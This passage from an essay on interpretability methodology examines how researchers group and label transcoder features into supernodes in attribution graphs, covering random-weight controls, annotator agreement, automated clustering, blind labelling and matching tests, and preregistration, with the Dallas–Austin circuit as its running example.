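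In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the right ones.

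For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when the team replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so that repeated words no longer had the same input. A random network still receives real text, and its weights preserve some of the text's structure, so a feature can respond reliably to "Dallas" even though the network has learned nothing about Dallas.

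The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the random networks they mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features would. The gap between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

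For supernodes, the concern is greatest in early layers, where a "Dallas" group made of single-word features could appear even in a network with random weights. Such a network would be much less likely to pass an entity-swap test, because its weights encode no information about capitals.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one test, which resembles an entity swap, a program learns which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72, and autoencoders whose decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.73. For the readability of their features, they scored 0.90 and 0.87 respectively.

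The near tie is less striking than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, so these vectors could still learn a good deal. When the team froze the decoder vectors completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still far from failure for directions that have nothing to do with the model. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a program can find a combination that produces the right edit even if no single feature in it corresponds to anything the model uses.

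A supernode is also a selected combination, so a successful swap could have the same explanation. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and don't claim that their numbers apply to them. One could check this directly by building attribution graphs from a transcoder with frozen random decoder vectors, grouping its features by the same rules and running the same swaps.

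## Grouping by algorithm or by a second person

Controls test a supernode after someone has made it. To reduce one researcher's influence on the grouping itself, a team can have a second person or a program group the same features. Comparing the two people's groups shows how much the grouping depends on who did it. A program applies the same rules to every graph, but people write those rules and decide what counts as a good result, so their expectations may still affect the groups through those choices.

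### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two researchers sort the features of the same pruned graph into groups without talking to each other. If their groups differ a lot, the diagram depends on who drew it. Matching groups could come from a real pattern in the features or from an expectation the researchers share.

A common way to score agreement between two annotators is to count the pairs of features that both put in the same group or both put in different groups. For example, eight features from a Dallas graph might include three that respond to Texas, two that respond to neighbouring states, and three that promote "Austin". The first annotator makes one group for each kind. The second merges the Texas and neighbouring-state features into a group called "southern states". Eight features make 28 pairs, and the annotators disagree only about the six that pair a Texas feature with a neighbouring-state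 feature. They agree on the other 22, or 79 percent.

That figure is flattering, because most pairs would end up in different groups under almost any sorting. The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement by chance. Let P₁ and P₂ be the number of pairs that each annotator put together, S the number that both put together, and T the total number of pairs. Then

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = P₁P₂/T and M = (P₁ + P₂)/2.

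E is the expected value of S if the features were assigned to groups at random, with the group sizes unchanged. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, P₁ = 7, P₂ = 13, S = 7 and T = 28, so E = 3.25, M = 10 and the index is 3.75/6.75, or about 0.56.

Supernodes complicate the calculation because annotators leave most features out. If the graph has 92 more features that both annotators leave out, counting those 92 as one group raises the index from 0.56 to more than 0.99, although the annotators still disagree about the same six pairs. The index also doesn't depend on names, so two people who group the same features get a perfect score even if one calls the group "Texas" and the other calls it "where Dallas is".

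Patel and colleagues, *ADAG*, and Birardi and Paulo all compare a program's work with a person's, but none of them reports how well two people agree on supernodes. Birardi and Paulo do give adjusted Rand indices of 0.24 to 0.62, depending on the domain, but these measure agreement between the four roles that their rules assign to features and the clusters that standard algorithms find in the same measurements. The indices show how closely the roles follow natural divisions in the data.

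Research on other kinds of circuit gives some reason to expect annotators to disagree. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a component of the small language model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. A second annotator who read different examples could reasonably have chosen another name.

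A conclusion can hold even when two groupings differ. The researchers could run the same intervention on both versions of the "Texas" group. If both change the answer in the same way, the causal result holds whichever version they publish, even if they haven't settled what to call the group.

### Clustering by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* replaces the human annotator with a clustering algorithm and a set of language models. Its main experiments group individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and not transcoder features, though the method can use either. For questions about state capitals, it works as follows:

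1. The program traces which neurons contributed to the five most likely next tokens and drops those below a threshold.
2. It computes an attribution profile for each remaining neuron on each prompt. One half records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation. The other half records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each candidate next token.
3. It measures how similar every two neurons are in their inputs and in their outputs, and combines the two similarities into one number.
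4. A clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into supernodes.
5. Language models describe each supernode's inputs and outputs, and another model condenses the descriptions into a short name.

The profiles are meant to fix a weakness in the usual evidence for labels, which is that a person reading text examples mostly looks at the token where a neuron is active and the words around it. In a test on randomly chosen neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back.

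In the third step, the program computes the cosine similarity a of two neurons' input profiles and b of their output profiles, and sets negative values to 0. It then takes the harmonic mean,

2ab / (a + b),

and averages it over the prompts where both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so b becomes 0. Their harmonic mean is 0. An ordinary average would be 0.45, which might be enough to put them in the same supernode, where their effects would partly cancel out. With 64 clusters, the harmonic mean left almost no pairs with entirely opposite effects in the same cluster. When the program instead joined the two halves of each profile and applied k-means, a standard clustering method, about 10 percent of pairs within clusters had opposite effects.

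The fourth step uses spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the algorithm computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates, and neurons with strong links end up close together. K-means then sorts them into k clusters.

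The researchers chose k, the number of clusters, by hand and used 64 for the capitals. This choice can affect how a supernode is named. With 64 clusters, most of the 50 states can each have their own. With 16, many would have to share, and a cluster that included Texas might reasonably be called "southern states". Because a person fixes the number of groups, the clustering can't show how finely the model itself distinguishes between states.

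The clusters are also not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how close a neuron is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. The chosen method scored 0.19 with 64 clusters. One variant scored 0.27, but its clusters were very uneven in size and combined more opposite effects. The researchers preferred balanced clusters, which makes sense for a readable diagram, but the model's mechanisms need not be similar in size.

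### Descriptions and interventions on the capitals

*ADAG* scores a description by giving it to a second language model, the simulator, which predicts the supernode's profile from the description and the prompts alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real profile.

The researchers tested this step on eight hand-made supernodes from earlier work on the Texas circuit. An expert annotator and a language model each described every supernode from the same evidence. For inputs, the human descriptions averaged 0.779 and the language model's 0.774. For outputs, the averages were 0.648 and 0.812.

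The language model's figure for each supernode comes from the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score that is reported. The paper mentions no such selection for the annotator. In a separate test of input descriptions, going from 5 samples to 20 raised the scores substantially. The language model's advantage on outputs is still fairly consistent, since it did better on seven of the eight supernodes and tied on the other. But people had made all eight groups, so this part of the study compares only descriptions and can't show that the algorithm groups neurons as well as a person does.

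The interventions test the automatic groups. Without any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting the cluster named "capital city first token" to 0 changed the answer to "Texas", at 93.4 percent. Setting "Dallas Texas" to 0 reduced "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The appendix lists 25 clusters for this prompt, and removing any one of the other 23 left "Austin" at about 88 percent or higher.

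Those 23 clusters are a useful comparison because they show that removing a cluster doesn't always change the model's answer. They are not a matched control, since clusters differ in size and influence. The first result also held on a second prompt, where removing "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California".

The "Dallas Texas" result is harder to interpret. People who draw this circuit by hand usually group Dallas and Texas features separately, because the claim is that the model goes from the city to the state. A cluster whose name includes both can't be used to test that step, and neither word in the name would lead us to expect Oklahoma.

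The names are less stable than the groups. One table in the appendix calls a cluster "Los Angeles California", and another calls the same cluster "state tokens". The cluster appears in the results for the California prompt but not for the Texas and Georgia prompts, which favours the first name. A reader who saw only the second table would have expected the cluster to matter for every state.

### Grouping by a language model

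Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases. First, it sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. Then it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50. Finally, it reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that seem out of place.

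To compare these supernodes with those in 15 hand-annotated graphs, the team had a language model describe each group and gave the description to a language-model judge. In the feature detection test, the judge has to pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In the text detection test, it has to pick which five of ten text samples activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
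|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Language model, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | Not applicable |

The most striking comparison, 93.4 percent against 66.6 percent, is also the least fair, because the full pipeline groups about six times as many features as the human annotators did. Patel and colleagues consider the runs on the top 50 and top 100 features the closest match to human group sizes, and in those runs the gap shrinks to 14–17 percentage points.

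Group size alone doesn't seem to explain the high score. Between the top 50 and the top 200, the groups nearly triple in size while the score barely changes. The score jumps only when the pipeline processes every feature. A likely reason is that the wrong options in the test come from features that the same method left ungrouped. If a person groups five Texas features and leaves out ten more, one of those ten can appear as a wrong option for "Texas" even though it fits the description. A pipeline that has sorted every feature leaves few ungrouped features that fit a group's description.

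The remaining gap may also reflect the feature detection test, which checks whether the descriptions of grouped features go together. The pipeline uses those same descriptions to form its groups. A person might group two features because they connect to the same later nodes, and would lose points because the descriptions don't mention those connections. On text detection, human and automatic groups of similar size score almost the same. Two other judge models gave much the same ranking on feature detection, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini judging its own work.

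### Recovering the intermediate step

The team then ran the pipeline on the 100 questions about capitals. It produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained relevant features but the pipeline didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

A prompt counted as a success if the expected name matched a supernode's label, and the researchers checked by hand for false matches. The 97 percent therefore measures how often a group with the expected name exists, not whether the group contains the right features or whether the model uses them as the name implies.

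Patel and colleagues partly address this problem with a steering check, in which suppressing or amplifying these supernodes changed the probability of the correct answer as expected. But they report a random-group control only for the interpretability scores, not for the steering check.

The omission matters because they had pruned these graphs to roughly the 40 to 80 most influential features, so nearly any group of those features might affect the answer.

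An experiment on addition shows that supernodes can score well on interpretability without revealing the mechanism. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 supernodes that the pipeline produced. Only 12 named an arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits or symbols in the problem, and most of the rest were groups for saying a number. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87 percent on feature detection, higher than the human groups had scored on their own graphs. A coherent group can still have no effect on the answer, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure coherence, not whether a group reveals meaningful structure.

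### Expectation in the instructions

In each grouping phase, GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and Gemma-2-2B's three most likely next tokens. Anyone who sees "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" together with "Austin" can guess that Texas belongs in between. GPT-5 mini is also instructed to produce a "cohesive attribution graph" that highlights the meaning of the prompt, in which a valid group should feel connected to at least one other.

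These instructions are reasonable for making a readable diagram, but they can hide unexpected mechanisms. Suppose Gemma-2-2B used an odd shortcut to reach "Austin". The group of features for that shortcut might look isolated, and the pipeline could discard it because it had no clear connection to the expected chain of reasoning. The finished graph would then match the expected reasoning more closely than the model's computation did.

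The instructions also affect how specific the names are. When describing a feature that promotes a tight cluster of tokens, such as one state, the language model should "prefer the specific entity" over a broader category. If a group could be called either "Texas" or "southern states", this rule favours "Texas" before anyone has tested either name.

The feature descriptions seem to constrain how the model names groups, so the names don't simply reflect its prior expectations. The instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt. On the one capitals graph without features for the intermediate step, the pipeline didn't invent a group for it. In the addition results, GPT-5 mini almost never named a group after a step in the calculation, though it could presumably describe how people carry digits. These cases don't show how the model handles borderline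 features.

Users' expectations can also influence other automatic methods. Birardi and Paulo's rule-based method, which performed about as well as the hand-made groups on the Dallas swaps, starts with the concepts that its users "expect to find in the graph". In *ADAG*, people choose the number of clusters and the criteria for a good clustering.

Researchers' expectations can also affect how they judge whether a method works. *ADAG* and Patel and colleagues both test their methods on the capitals circuit, which people had already described. Starting with a known case makes sense because a method that fails there is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. But if the features labeled "Texas" actually represent where Dallas is, a program that repeats the wrong label will pass the test and one that corrects it will fail.

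A language model used to group components may have been trained on the published answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the parts of a circuit and sorts them into clusters, and compared its work with expert explanations of six published circuits. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings and could infer others from superficial cues. Letting the agent design its own experiments also had no consistent advantage over giving the model a fixed set of results and asking for an answer in one pass.

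Anthropic published its account of the Dallas circuit in March 2025, so the training data of later language models could include it. Patel and colleagues do not test for this. It would help to run the pipeline on unpublished circuits, or on a small network whose mechanism the researchers had built in themselves.

### What a fixed procedure adds

The best reply to these objections is that a fixed procedure makes its assumptions easier to find and change. The instruction to prefer specific entities is in a published prompt, where anyone can question it, whereas a researcher with the same preference may never write it down or even notice it. A fixed procedure also allows a sensitivity test that no one can run on a person's judgement. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of their four main thresholds by 10 percent, at most 1.5 percent of features changed roles.

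A program can also work through every prompt in a set, so its failures appear alongside its successes. The three missing supernodes in the capitals study are informative because the researchers had fixed the list of 100 prompts. Someone who annotates one graph at a time can put a confusing one aside and pick a clearer example. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, and heavily pruned graphs cost about five cents each. Annotating 1,000 full graphs by hand, at one to two hours each, would take at least 1,000 hours.

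However, running a program on more prompts doesn't average out its mistakes. If its instructions favour "Texas" over "southern states", they will do so on every graph, so 100 matching results may reflect one decision made at the start. Two people are likely to make some different mistakes. Comparing a program's results with a person's, or with those of another program that uses different evidence, can expose errors that rerunning the same program cannot.

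Automatic review can catch some problems in completed work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a program that checks interpretability studies against their code and results. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, the program found that removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicted the claim that the circuit was important. Human reviewers had noted only that the justification was insufficient. The program could find this contradiction because the study included a random control.

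Researchers could directly test how the instruction about group specificity affects the results. The code from Patel and colleagues already supports other versions of this instruction, though the paper reports results only for the default. Rerunning the 100 capitals graphs with a neutral version would cost about five dollars. If many of the state groups became regional ones, the instruction would explain much of their apparent precision. If they stayed the same, the feature descriptions would better support the names, but researchers would still need to check whether those descriptions match what the features do in the model.

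## Blind labelling, prediction and scoring

Blinding means withholding information from someone whose judgement it could sway. A second annotator or a grouping program usually still has access to the prompt and the model's answer, and these could lead either one to the name "Texas". Readers need to know what the researchers hid, and from whom, to understand what a blind study protects against.

### What to hide, and from whom

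Researchers studying supernodes use judgement to name the features, predict what an intervention will do, and interpret the results. They can blind each of these steps separately.

| Form | Who is blind | What stays hidden | Claim it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labelling | The person who names the features | The prompt, the answer and the graph | The name |
| Blind prediction | The person who states the expected effects | The features and all results | The name and the arrows |
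| Blind scoring | The person who judges the outputs | Which features the researchers changed | The effect on the output |

A blind labeller reads the usual text examples and promoted tokens but doesn't know that the prompt mentions Dallas or that the model answered "Austin". If a feature responds to text about Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, the labeller therefore has no reason to favour the label "Texas". Having the blind labeller group the features as well helps protect the claim that they belong together from confirmation bias, but it doesn't show that they act as a unit.

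A blind predictor gets only the group labels and, before any run, writes down how suppressing each group should change the answer and the other groups. This quickly exposes a label as vague as "geography".

Blind scoring matters when someone has to read what the model wrote. Birardi and Paulo loosened their scoring rule after reading outputs that had failed it. If they had first mixed the failures from labelled and random sets and hidden which set each came from, they would have been equally likely to notice near misses from either. Blinding the scorer adds nothing when the measure is the probability of "Austin", because a program can record it.

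Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels before measuring any effects, so the results could not influence the labels. However, their labellers still knew the prompt, the answer and the graph.

### Evidence from medicine and physics

The best evidence that blinding changes results comes from clinical trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, so that the two sets of judgements concerned the same patients and the same treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, gives the results for subjective outcomes, meaning those that call for an assessor's judgement:

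- For yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment here, so if blinded assessors found 0.80, unblinded ones would typically find 0.51.
- On measurement scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).
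- For the time until an event, the hazard ratio was 0.73 times as large (0.57 to 0.93).

The same review pooled four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and found almost no difference, with a ratio of 1.01. One explanation is that an assessor's hopes have little effect on an objective outcome such as death. But results from this kind of research vary. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, covers 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and finds, with low certainty, that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. The result is similar for subjective outcomes alone. Certainty is higher, though still only moderate, for comparisons made within the same trial.

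In physics, where instruments take the measurements, bias can enter when researchers decide how to analyse the data and when to stop. For example, Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and later measurements approached the right one only gradually. Richard Feynman's explanation was that physicists searched harder for mistakes when their figure was well above Millikan's than when it was closer to his.

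Blind analysis is meant to prevent this. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) describes it as making a measurement without looking at the answer. For example, a program may add a secret constant to the result. If the true estimate is 5.2 and the constant is 3.1, the physicist sees 8.3 and can't tell whether it agrees with earlier work. The program removes the constant once the analysis is final. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman) reports at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' preconceptions affected past measurements. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from medicine, where researchers could compare blinded and unblinded judgements directly.

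MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) proposed that other sciences adopt blind analysis. In Christensen's summary of the proposal, researchers make every analytical decision and debug every program before anyone sees the relevant results. MacCoun and Perlmutter expect this to remove bias and also to lead investigators to find unexpected patterns and question their theories more.

### What carries over to a fixed model

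Some of the reasons for blinding a clinical trial don't apply to a language model. Patients who know which treatment they received report different results, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* puts the exaggeration at 0.56 standard deviations. A model with fixed weights doesn't react to the experimenter in this way.

The assessor's problem does apply wherever a person or a language model reads generated text and decides whether it counts as a success. The physicist's problem of deciding when to stop applies too. A researcher who tries several ranges of layers and steering factors until the result fits the diagram is doing what Feynman described.

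A secret constant wouldn't help much with that choice, however. Suppose three ranges of layers change the logit of "Austin" by −0.3, −1.4 and −0.6, and a program adds 2 to each figure. The researcher sees 1.7, 0.6 and 1.4 and can still pick the range with the strongest suppression. It would work better for the program to give the "Texas" group and several control groups code letters, so that the researcher chooses the settings for each group without knowing which is which. The controls would then automatically get as many tries as the "Texas" group.

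A public model also makes it easy to break the blinding, because anyone with the feature numbers can rerun a supernode intervention in seconds. In a trial, one person can keep the treatment codes locked away. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post on blinding in psychology, says that blinding an analysis takes at least two parties, a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who works on them. In circuit work, the data manager would withhold the feature numbers as well as the results. A judge can be blind to a circuit only once, but researchers can give exactly the same results to a new judge.

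### Blind tests that interpretability researchers have run

No published study appears to have blinded the labelling, prediction or scoring of hand-made supernodes. Researchers have tried related tests on single features.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) labelled features blind, explicitly to avoid confirmation bias. They worried that someone who had seen the text that activates a feature would look only for circuits that supported their first impression. So they picked random transcoder features in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and tried to work out from each feature's connections what it responded to. They could use activations and circuits computed on prompts, but they had to refer to the prompts and tokens by number, without seeing the words. They could also use anything that depended only on the weights, such as which words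 in the vocabulary would activate a feature most strongly.

In the case Dunefsky and colleagues describe most fully, the feature was strongly active on token 37 of one prompt. Earlier features showed that this token was a semicolon, with a year and a surname just before it and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that the feature detects semicolons in bracketed citations of several works. When they looked at the text, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

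That guess is impressive, and chance would rarely produce one so specific. But the researchers also decided when to stop and whether their guess had succeeded, and their method doesn't show how often a wrong guess would pass. The blinding was also imperfect, because features in the first layer often respond to a single token and so reveal much of the hidden prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues noticed this and added a stricter version that banned information about which of those features were active on the prompt. They used it in six case studies, out of a total they give as nine in one place and eight in another.

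Hiding the text while showing the connections is nearly the reverse of blind labelling for supernodes, where the labeller sees text examples but not the graph. The two methods could work well together, because if one person names a group from its text and another names it from its connections, any agreement is hard to explain by both having seen the same hint of the answer.

Other researchers have hidden each feature's source from the people rating it. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 sparse autoencoder features and judged each without knowing its source. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters scored 150 features from one model and seven raters scored 192 from another, in random order. The paper reports that a debugging problem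 let raters of one model's attention features know which part of the model they came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a similar test with five raters and 81 autoencoders, in which three designs got similar scores. This blinding stops raters from favouring a new method, but it doesn't test whether a feature's name is right, because raters only judge whether the feature seems interpretable.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) came closest to a blind test of names. They amplified a feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features, producing three sets of 12 short texts. A language model then read the first feature's description and had to pick the matching set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

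For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge succeeded 49 percent of the time with descriptions based on activating text and 57 percent with descriptions based on the tokens the feature promotes. Combining several kinds of evidence raised the success rate to about 66 percent. For features in MLP layers, which are more similar to those in an attribution graph, the best descriptions reached only 45 to 50 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, so a single failure is weak evidence against a description.

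They also tested descriptions on unseen text. A language model read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. About 67 percent of the residual-stream descriptions that combined activating text and promoted tokens passed, which is not very high given that any difference in the right direction counted as a pass.

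A description can pass this second test and fail the first. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives examples of features whose promoted tokens closely match the text that activates them, but which have no visible effect when amplified. If a blind predictor expects a "Texas" group to matter and it doesn't, the name may still correctly describe what activates the features, even though it doesn't describe what they do.

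Agreement between people who can see the label is a weaker test. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 features and agreed on whether an interpretation passed in 92.5 percent of cases (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). But two people can easily find the same wrong explanation plausible. To pick the right set of texts out of three, a person needs a description that distinguishes that set from the decoys.

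### Matching labels to effects on the Dallas prompt

Researchers could adapt the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues to a whole circuit. The Dallas diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes supernodes named "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A matching test on these five would work as follows:

1. A data manager fixes the members, the labels and the settings for every group, and chooses several decoy groups.
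2. A program gives all the groups code letters, suppresses each in turn, and records an effect profile, for example the five most likely next tokens and their probabilities.
3. A judge, who knows the prompt but nothing about the groups except the five labels, writes down what suppressing each one should do.
4. The judge then sees the coded profiles and matches one to each label.
5. The data manager opens the key and counts the correct matches.

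The profiles must not reveal which supernode was suppressed. If they listed changes in the named supernodes, the profile with the largest drop in "Texas" would obviously belong to "Texas". The simplest solution is to show only the model's output. It also helps to set the strength of each intervention so that all of them change the output by about the same amount. Otherwise a judge could match "say Austin" to the profile with the largest effect without thinking about what the label means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set intervention strengths in a similar way, using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

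Without decoys, there are 5! = 120 ways to match five labels to five profiles. A judge who guesses has a 1 in 5 chance with each label, so the expected number of correct matches is 5 × 1/5 = 1. The chance of getting all five right is 1/120, or 0.8 percent. With five decoys, the judge has ten profiles to choose from, and the chance of a perfect score falls to

1/(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 1/30,240.

| Correct matches | Chance without decoys | Chance with five decoys |
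|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | 59.8% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |

(Without decoys, a judge can't get exactly four right, because the last label would have only its own profile left.)

Decoys are useful mainly because they make a partly correct answer informative. A judge who guesses gets three or more matches right 9.2 percent of the time without decoys and 1.1 percent with five. The second figure assumes that the judge can't spot the decoys. Random features that barely change the output would be easy to rule out, and the chance of a perfect score by guessing would go back to 1/120. High-influence features, or random ones that disturb the output as much as the real groups, make better decoys.

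Partial scores matter because even a judge with perfect labels might not be able to match every supernode on one prompt. Going by the names, suppressing either "Dallas" or "Texas" should lead the model to name another state's capital, and suppressing either "capital" or "say a capital" should lead it to say something other than a capital. A judge who can identify "say Austin" but has to guess within each of these pairs will score one, three or five, averaging three, and will match all five only a quarter of the time.

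A second prompt, "The governor of Texas works in the city of", can break the ties because it contains neither "Dallas" nor "capital". The table shows the predictions based on the names for both prompts, assuming that the model also completes the second with "Austin" and that the "capital" features respond to the word itself.

| Group suppressed | Capital of the state containing Dallas | City where the governor of Texas works |
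|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Another state's capital | No change |
| "Texas" | Another state's capital | A city in another state |
| "capital" | Not a capital | No change |
| "say a capital" | Not a capital | Not a capital |
| "say Austin" | Less "Austin", replacement unclear | Less "Austin", replacement unclear |

No two rows are now the same in both columns, so a judge who sees both profiles for each group has a reason to prefer one complete match over every other.

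More prompts about the same five groups are not independent tests. A judge who always gives "Texas" to the second-largest effect, and is right by luck on the first prompt, may well be right on the next for the same reason. New circuits, with their own groups and labels, come closer to being independent. Over ten circuits with five labels each and no decoys, guessing gives an average of 10 correct matches out of 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A judge who averaged only three correct matches per circuit would get about 30, far more than luck could explain.

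Lin's two interventions on Gemma-2-2B are a small version of this test. A judge given the labels "capital" and "Texas" would probably match them correctly to the new answers, "Texas" and "Albany", but random guessing would also be right half the time.

Even a high score on the full test shows only that the labels carry information about the effects, and rival labels might carry just as much. To test a name, the data manager can give a second group of judges the same profiles with "southern states" in place of "Texas". If both groups score equally well, the test hasn't distinguished between the names, and the data manager needs to add a prompt for which the two names imply different effects, such as one about Miami.

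### Objections to blinding

The most serious objection to blind labelling is that a supernode's label is supposed to depend on the prompt. In the acronym study, a labeller who had never seen the prompt would have had little reason to mention the first letter of "digital". Patel and colleagues note that people interpret features using the prompt and the surrounding features in the graph as well as text examples. Hiding this context could remove useful information along with the bias.

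Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling in two stages. The labeller first names each feature without seeing the prompt, then revises the names after seeing the prompt and the graph, and the paper gives both versions. If a group was "southern states" before the labeller saw the prompt and "Texas" afterwards, readers know that the more specific name came from the context. That name may still be right, but it needs a separate test. The matching test doesn't require a blind labeller, so it can also check labels that depend on the prompt.

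Experts may also recognise the circuit. Anyone who works on attribution graphs and sees features for Texas, capitals and "Austin" will think of Dallas, just as Dunefsky and colleagues inferred hidden tokens from first-layer features. The data manager can mix in features from other prompts and, at the end, ask the labeller to guess which prompt the features came from. If most labellers guess correctly, the blinding failed, and the paper should report this.

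Outsiders could also do some of the labelling. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described features and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, and features from circuits for two tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5. The paper cautions that the choice of annotators certainly influenced the results. Outsiders may miss a technical pattern that a specialist would see at once, so a poor blind label from a crowdworker is weak evidence against the original name.

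A second, blind annotation would also roughly double the work on each graph. Clinical researchers often go without blinding even though they have much better evidence that it matters, according to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*. Blinding every exploratory graph would be excessive. A matching test takes less time than a second annotation because the judge reads only five labels and ten short profiles, and a team could reserve it for the few diagrams that a paper's conclusions depend on.

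Using a language model could further reduce the work this test requires. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5 mini read descriptions of features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a text. Three people did the same task, each making 450 predictions for 30 features, and their answers matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time. Matching labels to the effects of an intervention requires more reasoning, so researchers would need to compare people and language models on that task before relying on the model alone.

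Memory of the published results is a problem here, as it is for automatic grouping. A person or a language model that remembers the Dallas results could match the profiles even if the labels carried no information. To check for this, researchers could add several unpublished circuits of equal difficulty. If the judge does much better on Dallas, memory is probably helping, and only the scores on the unpublished circuits should count as evidence for the labels.

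## Preregistered interventions

A blind judge doesn't know which features the researchers changed, but the researchers may still have tried several steering factors and kept the one that worked. Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and the results that would count as failure before they run a test. Readers can then compare the record with the finished paper.

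### What registration fixes

Registration separates exploration, in which a researcher looks for a hypothesis, from testing, in which the hypothesis can fail. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on the Dallas prompt and finds one that makes "Austin" much less likely. This is a sensible way to find a setting, but the result is weak evidence for the diagram. If the researcher then registers that setting and gets the same result on a prompt about Houston, the earlier tries don't inflate the new result, because the researcher tested only one setting on that prompt.

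A registered prediction can come true even if the supernode's label is wrong, because a different label could have led researchers to predict the same drop in "Austin". Registration also doesn't make a control adequate. If researchers register a comparison with random low-influence features, the supernode will probably show the larger effect, just as it would have without registration.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

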